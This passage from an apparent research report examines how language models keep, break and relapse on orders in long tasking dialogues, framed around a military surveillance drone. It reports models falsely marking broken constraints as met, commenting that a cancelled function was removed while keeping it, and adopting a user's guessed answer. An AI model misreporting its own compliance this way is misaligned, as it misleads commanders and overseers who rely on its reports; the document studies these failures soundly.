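The seven models restated the constraints with an average accuracy of 97.3%. Kruthof also counted the conversations in which a model restated the constraints correctly but did not fully respect them in its final proposal. With Claude Opus 4.6 as judge, the share of such conversations ranged from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 93.4% for Llama-3.3-70B. With GPT-5.4 as judge, it ranged from 42.1% to 98.7%.

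The two judges disagree so widely on the levels that the levels mean little. The measure is strict because stretching one constraint counts, and 91% of the cases Opus counted only stretched a constraint. But the judges agree closely on the effect of the user's requests. On a scale from 0 to 4, Opus rated average adherence 0.32 points lower than in a single-message version, and GPT-5.4 rated it 0.34 points lower. Human raters found an outright violation in 7.7% of the single-message proposals they checked and in 36.6% of those written under pressure. The longest conversation filled only 6.3% of the model's context window, so a shortage of space cannot explain the result.

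The models' own compliance reports did not help detect these failures. Kruthof examined 282 cases in which a proposal from one of the five commercial models stretched or broke a constraint. In 229 of them, the model had listed that constraint in its final checklist. It marked the constraint as met in 223 and did not flag a problem in any. If a commander asks a model to repeat its orders and confirm that it is following them, the model could therefore repeat them perfectly but wrongly confirm that it is complying.

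Having the models review the brief partway through helped some of them. The share of conversations with a broken or stretched constraint fell from 55.4% to 36.0% for Qwen3-235B, but only from 93.4% to 92.1% for Llama-3.3-70B.

Similarly, in the surveillance flight, a commander might ask for a closer look at Bridge C, then for a clearer picture, then for the vehicles' number plates. None of these requests cancels the 300-metre altitude limit, but each gives the model a reason to fly lower. The model could descend below the limit while still stating it correctly.

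### Whether prohibitions fade sooner

The ban on crossing the river may be at particular risk. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) found that in long dialogues, models gradually stop obeying prohibitions but keep carrying out required actions. One possible reason is that a rule from turn 2 competes for the model's attention with everything written since. Another is that each required action leaves an example in the dialogue for the model to copy. A drone that reports every 15 minutes leaves many such examples, but staying on its own side of the river leaves none. The paper favours the first explanation for why prohibitions fade, but could not rule out that copying also helps to sustain the required actions.

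Other experiments suggest that models follow prohibitions relatively well. Among the eight types of constraint in Kruthof's briefs, models broke or stretched prohibitions least often, at 2.5%, compared with 19.8% for limits on resources. In EvolIF, models did best on rules about including or excluding particular content. Kruthof's conversations had only six turns, which may be too short for a prohibition to fade. EvolIF's best models lasted much longer, but a ban on a word is easy to follow in any one answer.

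### Following several orders at once

Most of the recall tests use one rule at a time, while a real mission has many. Suppose that a model follows each of eight orders 95% of the time. If the failures are independent, meaning that breaking one order makes breaking another neither more nor less likely, the chance that it follows all eight is

0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66

If a model follows each of eight orders 95% of the time, and its failures are independent, it would break at least one order about a third of the time. To follow all eight 95% of the time, it would have to follow each one about 99.4% of the time.

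If failures on different orders may not be independent, a 95% rate for each order implies only that the model follows all eight between 60% and 95% of the time. The rate is 95% if all the failures happen on the same occasions. It is 60% if no two failures coincide, because 8 × 5% = 40% of occasions then include a failure. The 66% calculated by assuming independence is close to the bottom of this range.

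Failures could well coincide, since a model that misreads the situation may drop several orders at once. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) tested 15 models and found that, with eight instructions in force, they followed each one 40.7% of the time on average and all eight 5.7% of the time. If failures were independent at that rate, the models would follow all eight less than 0.1% of the time.

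Much of this gap could come from averaging strong and weak models together. If one model follows each instruction 70% of the time and another 11% of the time, their average is about 40%. Even if each model's failures were independent, the stronger model would follow all eight instructions nearly 6% of the time, and the two models would average about 3%.

Zhu and Yuan's small test with two rules shows the same effect in real data. Across 34 outputs, models followed each rule 82.4% of the time and both rules 76.5% of the time, compared with the 68% expected if failures were independent. But Gemini-3.1-Pro failed on all five of its outputs. In the other 29 outputs, models followed one rule 27 times, the other 28 times, and both 26 times, almost exactly as independence predicts.

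Orders can also interfere with each other, which makes a model less likely to follow all of them. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) describes a case in which GPT-5-mini received eight instructions about the form of its answer. It obeyed one that asked for JSON, a strict data format, which made four others impossible to follow. The paper tested 231 pairs of instructions and set aside 15 that were logically incompatible. In about 12% of the remaining pairs, models failed to follow both instructions far more often than their success on each one would predict.

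The 95% in the calculation must also come from a test with all eight orders in force. In the 15-model experiment, models followed a single instruction 72% of the time when it was the only one, and the rate for each instruction fell by about 8% of its value with every instruction added. A model that reliably follows an order given alone may follow it much less reliably as part of a full mission.

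## Cancelled orders that are still carried out

After a commander cancels 15-minute reports, a model may confirm the change and still send another report 15 minutes later. Most tests of instruction following would miss this relapse because they check only whether a model keeps following instructions that are still in force. Zhu measured relapse directly in *Dead text or binding clause?*, using Python programming tasks.

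### What counts as a relapse

Zhu sets three conditions. First, the requirement must have shaped the model's answers while it was in force. Second, the user must then have withdrawn it, which in the main version of the test happens after some unrelated messages. Third, the model's later work must still follow the requirement, even though no current instruction calls for it.

Without the condition on adoption, a model that ignored an order from the start would get a perfect score for dropping it. The condition on behaviour means that mentioning a cancelled order doesn't count as a relapse. A drone's model can write "I have stopped watching Bridge A" without relapsing, but if the camera is still pointing at Bridge A, the model has relapsed whatever it writes.

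### The programming test

RELAPSE-Code, Zhu's test set, starts from 67 short Python problems. The user states the problem and then asks, in separate messages, for two, five or eight extra helper functions with given names, such as "audit_log". The functions can be empty. In the delayed version, the user next makes one or more neutral requests, for example to note the program's running time in its documentation, then cancels the second helper function by name and asks the model to keep the code lean. Another version leaves out the neutral requests, and a control version leaves out the cancellation.

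The model then writes one program, and a checker parses it to see whether it defines the cancelled function. An empty function doesn't affect whether the program works, so the result hardly depends on the model's skill at solving the problem. The wording is also unambiguous, so if the program still defines the function, the error is the model's.

The test has an important gap because the scripts contain only the user's messages, so the model has never written the helper function before the user cancels it. Zhu infers that the model had adopted the instruction from its handling of requirements still in force. It met 98.3% of them, and the helper functions were among the easiest, so it would almost certainly have written the function if asked for it before the cancellation. But the experiment does not show whether a model that has already sent four reports on schedule is more or less likely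 to relapse than one that has not yet acted on the order.

### More requirements, more relapse

Zhu ran the main experiment on Qwen3-8B, a small model with 8 billion parameters. The table gives the share of the model's programs that still contained the cancelled function.

| Helper functions requested | Cancelled at once | Cancelled after unrelated messages |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| 5 | 10.5% | 23.8% |
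| 8 | 30.4% | 40.3% |

In the delayed version, going from two functions to eight raised the relapse rate on 45 of the 67 problems and lowered it on one.

The number of requirements may not be the whole explanation, because two other things change with it. The helper functions are near copies of each other, so with eight of them the model has to write seven similar items and skip one. The distance between the order and its cancellation also grows, because the user always cancels the second function. Six more requests come in between when there are eight functions, and none when there are two. This distance seems to matter, since a few unrelated messages before the cancellation roughly doubled relapse with five functions in the table. An order with eight quite different parts might therefore produce less relapse than the last row shows.

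The number of messages after the cancellation had no detectable effect on the relapse rate. The rate was 23.3% immediately after the user withdrew the requirement, and it differed by less than two percentage points between the shortest and longest distances Zhu compared, which extended to eight turns. Varshney and Yadav found a similarly flat rate for formatting rules in another 8-billion-parameter model.

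Two stronger models, Qwen3-Max and Kimi K2.7 Code, never relapsed in 600 and 594 trials respectively. Zhu had to run the Kimi trials twice because, in the first run, the model often used its whole output limit on reasoning and returned nothing. An empty answer cannot contain a cancelled function, so those trials could not reveal a relapse. The second run had a higher limit and very few empty answers.

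These zeros are good evidence that relapse becomes rarer as models improve, but they do not rule out a low rate. The test was also easy. Qwen3-8B almost never relapsed with two functions, so a stronger model may start to relapse only with more than eight. A base order with annexes contains far more than eight instructions, and Zhu did not test that many.

### Why an acknowledgement is weak evidence

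A model can relapse even when it has not lost track of the cancellation. In one of Zhu's programs, the model defined the cancelled function and wrote next to it, "This was removed as per the latest instruction". In another, it described the function as no longer needed, defined it anyway, and told the user at the end that it had taken the function out. The model could not have written either remark if it had lost track of the cancellation.

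The relapse rate stays flat after cancellation, which also fits poorly with forgetting, since forgetting should get worse as more text follows. Relapse does not come from a general weakness at following instructions either. In an early trial under heavier load, the model almost never failed to follow requirements still in force, but its relapse rate ranged from 10% to 65%.

The false comments also misled a human rater. Zhu had the rater label 182 programs without seeing the checker's verdicts. The rater and the checker disagreed on four programs, and in each the rater had missed a function that was present next to a comment saying it had been removed.

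Zhu describes these acknowledgements as occasional but gives no rate, so it is unclear how much one should reassure a commander. An acknowledgement does show that the model received the cancellation and could state it. Kruthof's models similarly marked constraints as met in their checklists after breaking them. In both cases, the reliable way to tell whether the model complied is to check what it did.

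### Agents and stronger models

Few experiments directly test relapse in the strongest models, and those on agents mostly measure something similar. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) came closest to a direct test in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, where they gave agents a purchasing project with up to 18 steps. Partway through, the user cancelled one step and later asked for its status. The correct reply was that the step had been cancelled. To carry out a step, the agent had to write a line containing the step's code and the number of the current request.

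Working only from the conversation, Qwen3-235B wrote that line for the cancelled step on 22% to 28% of these occasions. When it reasoned in writing first, the rate fell to 1% or 2%. Most of these lines were probably not attempts to do the work, because the agent often quoted the code while refusing, and the main scoring counted that as carrying out the step. In a revised version of the test, Qwen3-235B made 37 such errors in one set of 128 projects and 30 in another, but none remained when the researchers excluded lines inside refusals. The same exclusion reduced the smaller Qwen3.6-35B's errors from 29 to 18, so some of them appear to be real attempts to carry out cancelled steps.

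The software that reads the reply determines whether the distinction matters. If a program scans the text for booking lines and acts on every one, it places the order even when the model quotes the line in a refusal.

Zhang and colleagues also gave the agents real tools, so carrying out a step required a separate command. Neither model ran a cancelled step in its 50 projects when working from the conversation alone. When no program blocked cancelled steps, the only two that were run came from Qwen3.6-35B, in a version that also showed it a checklist. This is encouraging, but a question about progress is only a mild temptation to run a cancelled step, and it does not test an agent whose routine would naturally bring it back to that step.

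In the same experiments, when the user asked again for a step that was already finished, Qwen3.6-35B booked it a second time in 103 of 227 cases. In 58 of those 103, it first wrote that the step was done and that it would book nothing new. With real tools, it repeated finished steps only about 2% of the time. An agent that has to issue a separate command may therefore contradict itself less than one that writes its commands as lines in its prose.

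DeepSeek V4 Pro was the strongest model in the study. When it received a message from a separate program that the step in question was cancelled, it declined all 42 times, both with and without written reasoning. This shows that it can act on an explicit status message, but not that it can track cancellations itself, since the program did that.

In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) interrupted web-browsing agents partway through 165 tasks with a message from the user that added, corrected or withdrew a detail. They compared the results with runs in which the agent never received the update. Agents that did not receive a correction almost always failed. Claude Opus 4.5 did receive it and succeeded in more than half the tasks, so it must have acted on the new version in those. Agents that did not receive a withdrawal succeeded much more often than those that did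 not receive a correction. Success after a withdrawal is therefore weak evidence that an agent dropped the withdrawn detail, and the benchmark cannot be used to calculate a relapse rate.

One of their examples shows another way an old instruction can remain in effect. An agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user specified a different starting point. The agent can fail by acknowledging the change but leaving the old starting point in the map's "From" field, so the website computes both times for the wrong journey. The user added a detail here rather than cancelling one, but a cancelled setting could persist in the same way.

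### Possible causes

Nobody has yet established why models return to cancelled orders, but Zhu suggests copying as a possible cause. Language models contain components called induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current text and make whatever followed it more likely to come next. A model that has begun a list of helper functions could copy the next name from the user's list, even if that function has been cancelled. Zhu did not test this explanation, which would require examining the model's internals.

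In RELAPSE-Code, the model could copy only from the user's requests, whereas a long mission also contains the model's own reports. But earlier output can also keep an agent from repeating itself. When Zhang and colleagues erased Qwen3-235B's record of having done a step, the share of replies that repeated the step rose from 21% to 79%. Old reports could well encourage repetition instead, because they show that reporting was routine, not that the work was finished. This too is untested.

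Another possible explanation is priming. A cancellation usually has to name the order it withdraws, which puts the name back into the context just before the model answers. The evidence is mixed. Varshney and Yadav saw 38.0% relapse when they listed withdrawn rules under a "do not follow" heading, compared with 14.8% when they listed only current rules. In Zhu's repair experiments, however, a one-sentence reminder of the cancellation lowered relapse. The two studies used different models and different kinds of rule, so both results can be true. Comparing a cancellation that names the order ("drop the audit_log function") with one that refers to it indirectly ("drop the second function I asked for") would be a cleaner test of priming, but neither study did this.

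Because the helper functions are similar, a simpler explanation may be that the model is completing a familiar set. Zhu's test does not mix the cancelled function with other kinds of requirements, which would show whether this matters. Training may contribute too, since Varshney and Yadav found that teaching a small model to obey rules better also made it relapse more.

Zhu also does not know why the stronger models avoided relapse, so it is hard to say whether they would still avoid it in longer dialogues or with other kinds of orders.

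### Predicting a relapse

Zhu also built a probe that estimates, before the model delivers its answer, how strongly a requirement is influencing that answer. The probe prepares two versions of the instructions, one complete and one with neutral filler of the same length in place of the requirement. The model answers both versions several times, and the checker counts how often the function appears. If the function appeared in 90% of the answers to the complete version and 10% of the answers to the other, the requirement's effect would be 0.8.

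Replacing the requirement with filler keeps everything else in the same position. In a small comparison on ten requirements, the results of this method and of deleting the requirement agreed no better than chance. The probe stops once its estimates are reliable enough, or after 30 rounds. It needed 21.2 samples on average.

Zhu used the probe's estimate to rank 134 dialogues by their risk of a later relapse, and scored the ranking by its AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUROC is the probability that the probe gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen dialogue that ends in a relapse than to a randomly chosen one that does not, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The probe scored 0.897 for relapses eight turns ahead, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.829 to 0.963.

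This is a good ranking, but an operator would also have to choose the level of risk that triggers an alarm. Suppose relapse follows 5% of cancellations, and the alarm goes off in 80% of relapses and 15% of harmless cases, which is possible with an AUROC of about 0.9. Out of 1,000 cancellations, it would catch 40 of the 50 relapses and raise about 142 false alarms, so fewer than a quarter of the alarms would be real.

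The probe also takes about 15 times as much computation as the task itself, according to Zhu. Its accuracy is known only for Qwen3-8B, because the stronger models produced no relapses to predict. A drone's software could use a similar method, if time allows, by sampling the model's next command twenty times without sending any of the results.

### Relapse in the surveillance flight

The 15-minute reports resemble Zhu's helper functions more than the other orders that the commander changes during the flight. An extra report is easy to produce, barely interferes with the rest of the mission, and continues a routine. Bridge A is a less exact match, because the drone has one camera and must neglect Bridge C or Road B to look at it. Zhu's experiment is least informative about the low-flight exception, because the exception was a permission and Zhu tested only requirements. Acting on that exception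 after it is cancelled is the most serious relapse of the three, because it also breaks the altitude limit.

Relapse was as common immediately after a cancellation as several turns later, so an examiner does not need a long dialogue to look for it. The first report that would have been due is a reasonable place to start. But one silent quarter of an hour does not settle the matter, because the cancelled schedule gives the model a new opportunity to relapse every 15 minutes. Suppose it sends an unwanted report on 5% of these occasions. Over three hours there are twelve, and if they are independent, the chance of at least one unwanted report is

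1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 0.46

The chance is lower if the relapses cluster in a few flights. Zhu collected one program per dialogue, so the experiment cannot show whether they cluster.

The examiner should rely on the report times, the camera's direction and the altimeter, and should not treat the model's confirmation alone as evidence.

The old order can also take effect when the model makes no mistake. If the software has already sent the autopilot a route to Bridge A, the drone may keep flying there after the model has switched to Bridge C. *Serving a Revisable World* (Zhang, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related problem in the software that runs language models. When a user revises a task, output from the old version may still be waiting for delivery, and work it started may still be running. The paper's system first withdraws the old version's permission to publish anything, then clears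 up what remains of it. A drone needs the same protection for commands already on their way to the autopilot. An examiner should also record when the software issued each command, to avoid blaming the model for a command issued before message 1 arrived.

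## Conflicting orders and which one the model follows

Two orders can conflict even though nobody has cancelled either of them. Two headquarters may have sent them without seeing each other's messages, or one officer may have forgotten an earlier instruction. If neither message specifies which order prevails, the recipient needs a rule for choosing. The three traditional rules in law are to follow the higher authority (*lex superior*), the later order (*lex posterior*), or the more specific order (*lex specialis*).

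### Three rules and one bridge

Suppose the surveillance drone is flying towards Bridge C. The brigade, the highest headquarters involved, has a standing rule that all drones must fly between 300 and 400 metres. The battalion, which answers to the brigade and directs this flight, made an exception in its base order that morning, requiring the drone to stay above 500 metres within a kilometre of the bridge. At 1000 the battalion sends a new message, "Fly below 200 metres for the rest of the flight." At the bridge, the drone can obey only one of these three instructions.

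| Rule for choosing | Order that prevails | Altitude at Bridge C |
|---|---|---|
| Higher authority | Brigade's standing rule | 300 to 400 metres |
| Later order | Battalion's message at 1000 | Below 200 metres |
| More specific order | Battalion's exception for Bridge C | Above 500 metres |

Each rule relies on an assumption about the senders. The brigade may know something that the battalion doesn't, such as a helicopter route at 150 metres. The newest message probably reflects the newest information, if its author remembered the older orders. Whoever wrote an exception for one bridge must have thought about that bridge, perhaps because of a gun beside it. None of the messages includes a reason, so the model can't check these assumptions.

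Applying the rules in sequence only partly resolves the conflict. If authority comes first, the brigade's order overrides both battalion orders, unless the brigade lets battalions make local changes. If it does, the two battalion orders still conflict. Under a common legal maxim, a later general rule does not repeal an earlier special one, so the drone would climb above 500 metres near the bridge. But "for the rest of the flight" could also mean that the battalion wanted to cancel every earlier altitude limit, including its own exception.

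### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, ranks instructions first by authority and then by date. It defines five levels of authority. Root rules come first, and nobody can override them in a conversation. System rules set by OpenAI come next, followed by instructions from the developer who built the application, instructions from the user, and finally guidelines, which are defaults that context alone can override.

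The model should first collect every instruction that might apply. It should then drop any that conflict with the wording or intent of a higher-level instruction, any that a later message at the same level supersedes, and any that look like mistakes. A later instruction supersedes an earlier one if it contradicts it, overrides it or makes it irrelevant. Specificity is not a ground for dropping an instruction. A model could still keep the exception for Bridge C by reasoning about what the battalion intended, since the document also tells it to consider the purpose behind an instruction. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe updates to the document in December 2025 and August 2026 and mention no change to these rules.

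Each instruction gets the level of the message that contains it, which need not match the military rank of the person who gave it. If all three altitude orders arrive as user messages, they have equal authority, and the model follows the latest one, which sends the drone below 200 metres. If the developer has put the brigade's rule in the developer message, that rule takes precedence and the drone stays between 300 and 400 metres.

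The orders might also reach the model through a tool, such as a program that fetches radio traffic. Tool outputs have no authority by default, so the model should treat the orders as information unless a higher-level instruction gives them authority. In October 2025, OpenAI softened this rule slightly to let a model treat a relevant tool output as having implicit authority if that fits the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects.

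A developer's choice about where to put each message can therefore determine the drone's altitude. The developer can prevent this by describing the military chain of command in the developer message, including which headquarters may make exceptions to whose rules.

OpenAI's scheme also distinguishes defaults that context can override from those that only an explicit instruction can override. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the second kind, which includes truthfulness, should not drift unnoticed during a conversation. This distinction would suit military orders, since a commander could mark the ban on crossing the river as an order that only a message naming it can lift.

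Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* lists three parties that its Claude models serve: Anthropic itself, the operators who build products on the model, and the end users. A brigade and a battalion could easily both count as users, in which case these categories would not rank one above the other. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) notes that some of Anthropic's models for specialised uses do not fully fit the document. A military buyer of a specialised model should therefore ask which rules the model was trained on.

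### How well models apply priorities

These documents describe intended behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully match it. For example, training can lag behind the text, or a model can learn to give the right answers in training for reasons that don't hold in new situations.

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) measured how well OpenAI's models follow the Model Spec, using 596 short prompts. In one of them, the developer orders the model to make every reply a single haiku. The user then asks for three romantic haiku to choose from. The model should write only one, because the developer's order outranks the user's later, more specific request.

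GPT-5 Thinking graded every reply, including its own. GPT-4o complied with the Model Spec 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89%, and the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. These scores cover the whole Model Spec, including honesty and tone, so they don't measure how often a model resolves conflicts correctly. Guo and Wolfe also caution against relying too much on the absolute scores, because they did not weight the prompts by importance or by how often such cases arise. The prompts cover simple, everyday situations, and Guo and Wolfe plan to add longer conversations later.

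Han (2025), in *Can Language Models Follow Multiple Turns of Entangled Instructions?*, tested conflicts more directly. Han first showed that MT-Bench, an established conversation test, barely requires a model to remember earlier instructions. GPT-3.5-turbo averaged 7.94 on it whether it saw the whole conversation or only the latest instruction.

Han therefore built MultiTurnInstruct, a set of about 1,100 conversations covering nine tasks. In the prioritisation task, the model receives a stream of commands of varying importance about things such as calendar events, room temperature and lighting. It must carry out each command only if it does not conflict with a more important one. For example, the model should ignore a minor request for 23 degrees if a more important order was to keep the room at 20.

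Two other tasks test whether the model follows a standing restriction when it handles a later request. In one, the user asks the model to keep certain details secret, such as a credit card number, and later asks it to write an email replying to a message that contains them. In the other, the user describes their diet and then asks for, say, the recipe with the fewest calories. The right answer is the lowest-calorie recipe that the diet allows, even if another recipe on the list has fewer calories.

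GPT-4o led on six of the nine tasks. Models that were good at repeating earlier instructions were generally also good at tracking changes and switching between tasks. Success on those tasks was a much weaker guide to performance on the three that involve conflicts, and prioritisation was least related to the other tasks. Larger models reasoned better but still struggled with conflicting instructions, while the Mistral models handled them relatively well despite being weak at retrieving and tracking information. A unit that picks a model for its memory may therefore get one that is no better at choosing between orders.

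Forgetting does not explain much of this. When Han asked GPT-4o to repeat an earlier instruction, 61% of its answers got a perfect score for matching the original wording. That fits the earlier experiments in which models broke rules they could still state. Han also examined two failures by Llama-3.2 and found that the model's attention concentrated on the latest message. In one of them, little attention went to the request for secrecy. Two examples can't establish a cause, however, and the models in this study are now old.

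The prioritisation task tests whether a model can apply a ranking it has been given. The three altitude orders come without a ranking, so an examiner would need to vary authority, date and specificity separately to find out which rule a model tends to follow. If two orders, A and B, conflict, A can come from the higher or the lower headquarters, arrive earlier or later than B, and be more or less specific. That makes 2³ = 8 arrangements. In two of them, all three rules favour the same order, so choosing the other is an error. In the other six, the rules conflict, and the model's choices show how much weight it gives to each.

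The haiku prompt tests only one of the eight arrangements, in which authority favours one order while date and specificity favour the other. A model that passes might be following the developer's instruction because of its authority, or just because it came first. The examiner should also swap the contents of the two orders, because a model that always picks the higher altitude may be choosing it only because it is higher. Each arrangement needs several wordings and repeated runs, because Laban and colleagues found that results varied considerably between identical conversations.

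### When someone questions the model's answer

A commander who thinks the model has made a mistake may ask whether it is sure. Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026), in *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, found that models react to such questions in very different ways. They gave five models 2,511 arithmetic problems that had an answer and 2,600 that did not, for example because a fact was missing. After each reply, they continued the conversation in three separate versions, in which the user asked "Are you sure?", asked whether the model was sure of its specific answer, or suggested a different answer ("Shouldn't it be 36?"). None of the solvable problems had 36 as its answer.

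The table shows what happened on the solvable problems. The ranges cover the three kinds of question.

| Model | Correct answers it kept | Wrong answers it corrected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.2–99.5% | About 5–10% |
| Phi-4 | 97.0–99.7% | About 5–10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.0–98.3% | 11.8–23.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70-billion-parameter version) | 56.6–69.1% | 62–70% |
| Mistral-7B | 63.1–92.2% | At most 62.1% |

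When asked "Are you sure?", GPT-4o almost never gave up a correct answer, but it also kept more than 70% of its wrong ones. A commander who hears "yes" from it therefore learns very little. DeepSeek corrected most of its mistakes but also abandoned many correct answers. Out of 100 solvable problems, it would get about 95 right at first, then abandon about 41 of those answers and correct about three of its five mistakes when questioned.

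Wording made the most difference to Mistral-7B. It kept 92.2% of its correct answers when the user repeated its answer, but only 63.8% when the user asked whether it was sure.

Some of these figures are uncertain. Claude got only about 50 solvable problems wrong, so the difference between 11.8% and 23.5% is roughly six problems. The scoring counts only the final answer that the model puts in a marked box and treats a missing one as wrong, so a model that confirmed its answer without repeating it may have lost credit. In an appendix, Lachenmaier and colleagues put DeepSeek's accuracy on solvable problems after the questioning at 37%, which is impossible if it first got 95% right and then kept more than half of those answers. The differences between the models are probably real, but the size of DeepSeek's losses is uncertain.

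The problems without an answer are closer to a conflict between orders, because in both cases the text alone doesn't settle what the answer should be. When the user suggested 36, Claude gave that answer to 1,127 of the 2,600 problems, although it had kept nearly all its correct answers to solvable ones. GPT-4o was hardly more likely to answer 36 after the suggestion than after the other two questions. If Claude treats conflicting orders the same way, a remark such as "Shouldn't it be 150 metres?" could decide the drone's altitude, even if the person asking was only guessing.

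The user in this experiment never supplied the right answer, but a commander usually would ("You're watching Bridge A. Go to Bridge C"). Models may accept a correction like that much more readily. The arithmetic also has a right answer whatever the user thinks, while commanders decide what their own orders mean, so if the commander writes "I meant Bridge C", the model should accept it. But if the commander writes "You're at 250 metres" while the altimeter shows 320, the model should report the reading before it climbs. An examiner should test both kinds of correction, because a model that always yields would handle only the first kind correctly.

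### Choosing by rule or asking the commander

A fixed rule for choosing between conflicting orders is fast, and anyone who knows it can predict what the model will do. It also works when the radio is down. But it can produce a result that none of the senders wanted, and the model can find out what they did want only by asking them.

OpenAI tells its models to combine the two. When the user's intent is unclear, the model should make a safe guess if it can, state its assumptions, and ask where appropriate. Before an action that could have serious consequences, it should lean towards asking when the user may have made a mistake or the source of an instruction is unclear. The battalion's message at 1000 could meet both conditions, since its author may have forgotten the brigade's rule. But OpenAI also warns against asking for confirmation of trivial actions, because people who receive too many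 such requests may start approving them automatically.

If two root rules conflict, the model should default to inaction. A drone in the air cannot be fully inactive, because it must fly at some altitude while it waits, but it can wait where the risk is lowest. Flying at 350 metres, more than a kilometre from the bridge, it complies with the brigade's order and stays outside the area of the exception, leaving only the battalion's latest message unfulfilled.

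Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 60% chance that the battalion's message should prevail, perhaps because the brigade has approved the descent. If the brigade has not approved it, descending could put the drone in the path of a helicopter, which counts as 100 units of harm. Staying high for the rest of the flight when the battalion was entitled to send the drone lower counts as 10, because the pictures are worse. Asking a question counts as 1 for the interruption, plus another 1 if the drone should have been low during the five minutes before the reply.

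| Action | Cost if the battalion's message prevails (60%) | Cost if the brigade's rule prevails (40%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descend at once | 0 | 100 | 40 |
| Stay at 350 metres for the rest of the flight | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Stay at 350 metres and ask | 2 | 1 | 1.6 |

Descending is the worst choice here, even though the battalion's message is more likely to be valid. Even if no reply ever comes, the loss from asking is 7, far less than 40.

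Urgency can reverse the result. Suppose the flight's only purpose is to identify one truck, which will cross the bridge in two minutes, and missing it counts as a loss of 100. The reply would come too late, so staying high has an expected loss of 60 whether or not the model asks, and asking adds 1. Descending still has an expected loss of 40, which is now the lowest. Few commanders would want a model to conclude on its own that identifying a truck is worth risking a collision. They can avoid this by deciding before the flight what the drone should do if orders conflict and nobody answers in time.

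Asking also depends on the model noticing the conflict, and models often continue when they should stop. In Lachenmaier and colleagues' experiment, models responded appropriately to between 18% and 45% of the unanswerable problems. In many other cases, they mentioned that something was wrong but answered anyway. According to an automatic classifier that was about 75% accurate, Claude mentioned a flaw in 69.7% of its wrong answers to these problems and Phi-4 in 42.2%. Together, these rates imply that the models answered between roughly 18% and 38% of all such problems without any sign of doubt. A drone's model could similarly log that its altitude orders conflict and still descend.

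The question also has to reach someone who can settle the matter. The model should ask whether the brigade has approved the descent. If it only asks the battalion to confirm that it wants the drone below 200 metres, the battalion may say yes without resolving the conflict with the brigade's rule. The model should also name both orders and give the altitude at which the drone is waiting, so that the officer who reads the message knows how much time there is to check for approval.

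## How repeated changes and condensed histories add errors

A tasking dialogue can be long in several ways. The commander may have changed the orders many times. The dialogue may contain a lot of text, such as routine position reports, even though the orders hardly changed. Or it may have exceeded the context window, so the software replaced the older part with a summary. One surveillance flight might produce 200 reports under a single order, while on another of the same length the commander sends the drone to a new bridge every ten minutes. Shorter reports would reduce errors on both flights if the errors come from the amount of text, but would do little for the second flight if they come from the changes.

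### Changes to a task with a known answer

Testing many changes is laborious because each one can alter the right answer, which someone then has to work out again. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, avoided this work by building conversations backwards. They used a problem with a known answer as the final request, then invented earlier turns that lead up to it. The known answer therefore stays correct however often the user changes course in those earlier turns.

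A language model first splits the problem into a task and its details. The user can then make three kinds of change:

- A reveal gives a detail that the user had not yet mentioned. Someone who asked for a restaurant in New York adds that they are vegan.
- A revision replaces a detail that the user gave earlier, such as New York with Brooklyn.
- A switch moves to another task that keeps some of the details. Having found a restaurant, the user wants to book a table.

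In a tasking dialogue, these changes would be an addition, an amendment and a replacement of the whole task. For each revision, a model generates a wrong value, which the user gives first and corrects later. For each switch, it generates an earlier task, which the user later replaces. Tack and colleagues discarded conversations in which a made-up detail would have changed the final answer.

The table gives the percentage of final answers that GPT 5.5 got right on 200 school maths problems and 100 database questions.

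| Changes before the final answer | Maths | Database questions |
|---|---|---|
| None (whole problem in one message) | 99.0 | 80.0 |
| Two reveals | 96.0 | 76.0 |
| Two revisions | 97.0 | 77.0 |
| Two switches | 87.5 | 65.0 |
| Two revisions and two switches | 84.5 | 68.0 |
| Two of each kind | 80.5 | 71.0 |

Switches caused most of the added errors. The number of messages cannot explain this, because a conversation has three turns whether it contains two reveals, two revisions or two switches.

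On the maths problems, GPT 5.5 lost 18.5 points when all six changes came in one conversation, close to the 16.5-point sum of its separate losses from the three kinds of change. The errors mostly added up, with little sign that one kind of change made another more harmful. All nine models in the study lost between 16% and 23% of their maths score after six changes. On the database questions, however, GPT 5.5 did better with all six changes than with two switches alone, although the gap of six questions in 100 could be chance.

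Tack and colleagues also asked GPT 5.1 to state what the user currently wanted at the end of every turn of the maths conversations, and a second model marked the statements. GPT 5.1 scored 98% with two reveals and 96% with two revisions, but 89% with one switch and 82% with two. This differs from the experiments on standing rules, where models could usually state the rule they broke. After a switch, the model sometimes misidentifies the task, so asking it to state the task could expose the error. The test did not include GPT 5.5, but its share of correct final answers after two switches was almost the same as GPT 5.1's.

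Models did worse when reveals or revisions followed a switch than when the final question came straight after it. A drone would face the same difficulty if the commander replaced the bridge watch with a convoy escort and then amended the escort twice, because it would have to combine the new details with the river ban from the base order. Changing conversations also lowered scores more on harder problems. When the researchers withheld a hint that explains the database, GPT 5.5's score fell by a relative 3.6% on single messages and 9.0% in changing conversations. Repeating the full current request at every turn recovered part of the loss.

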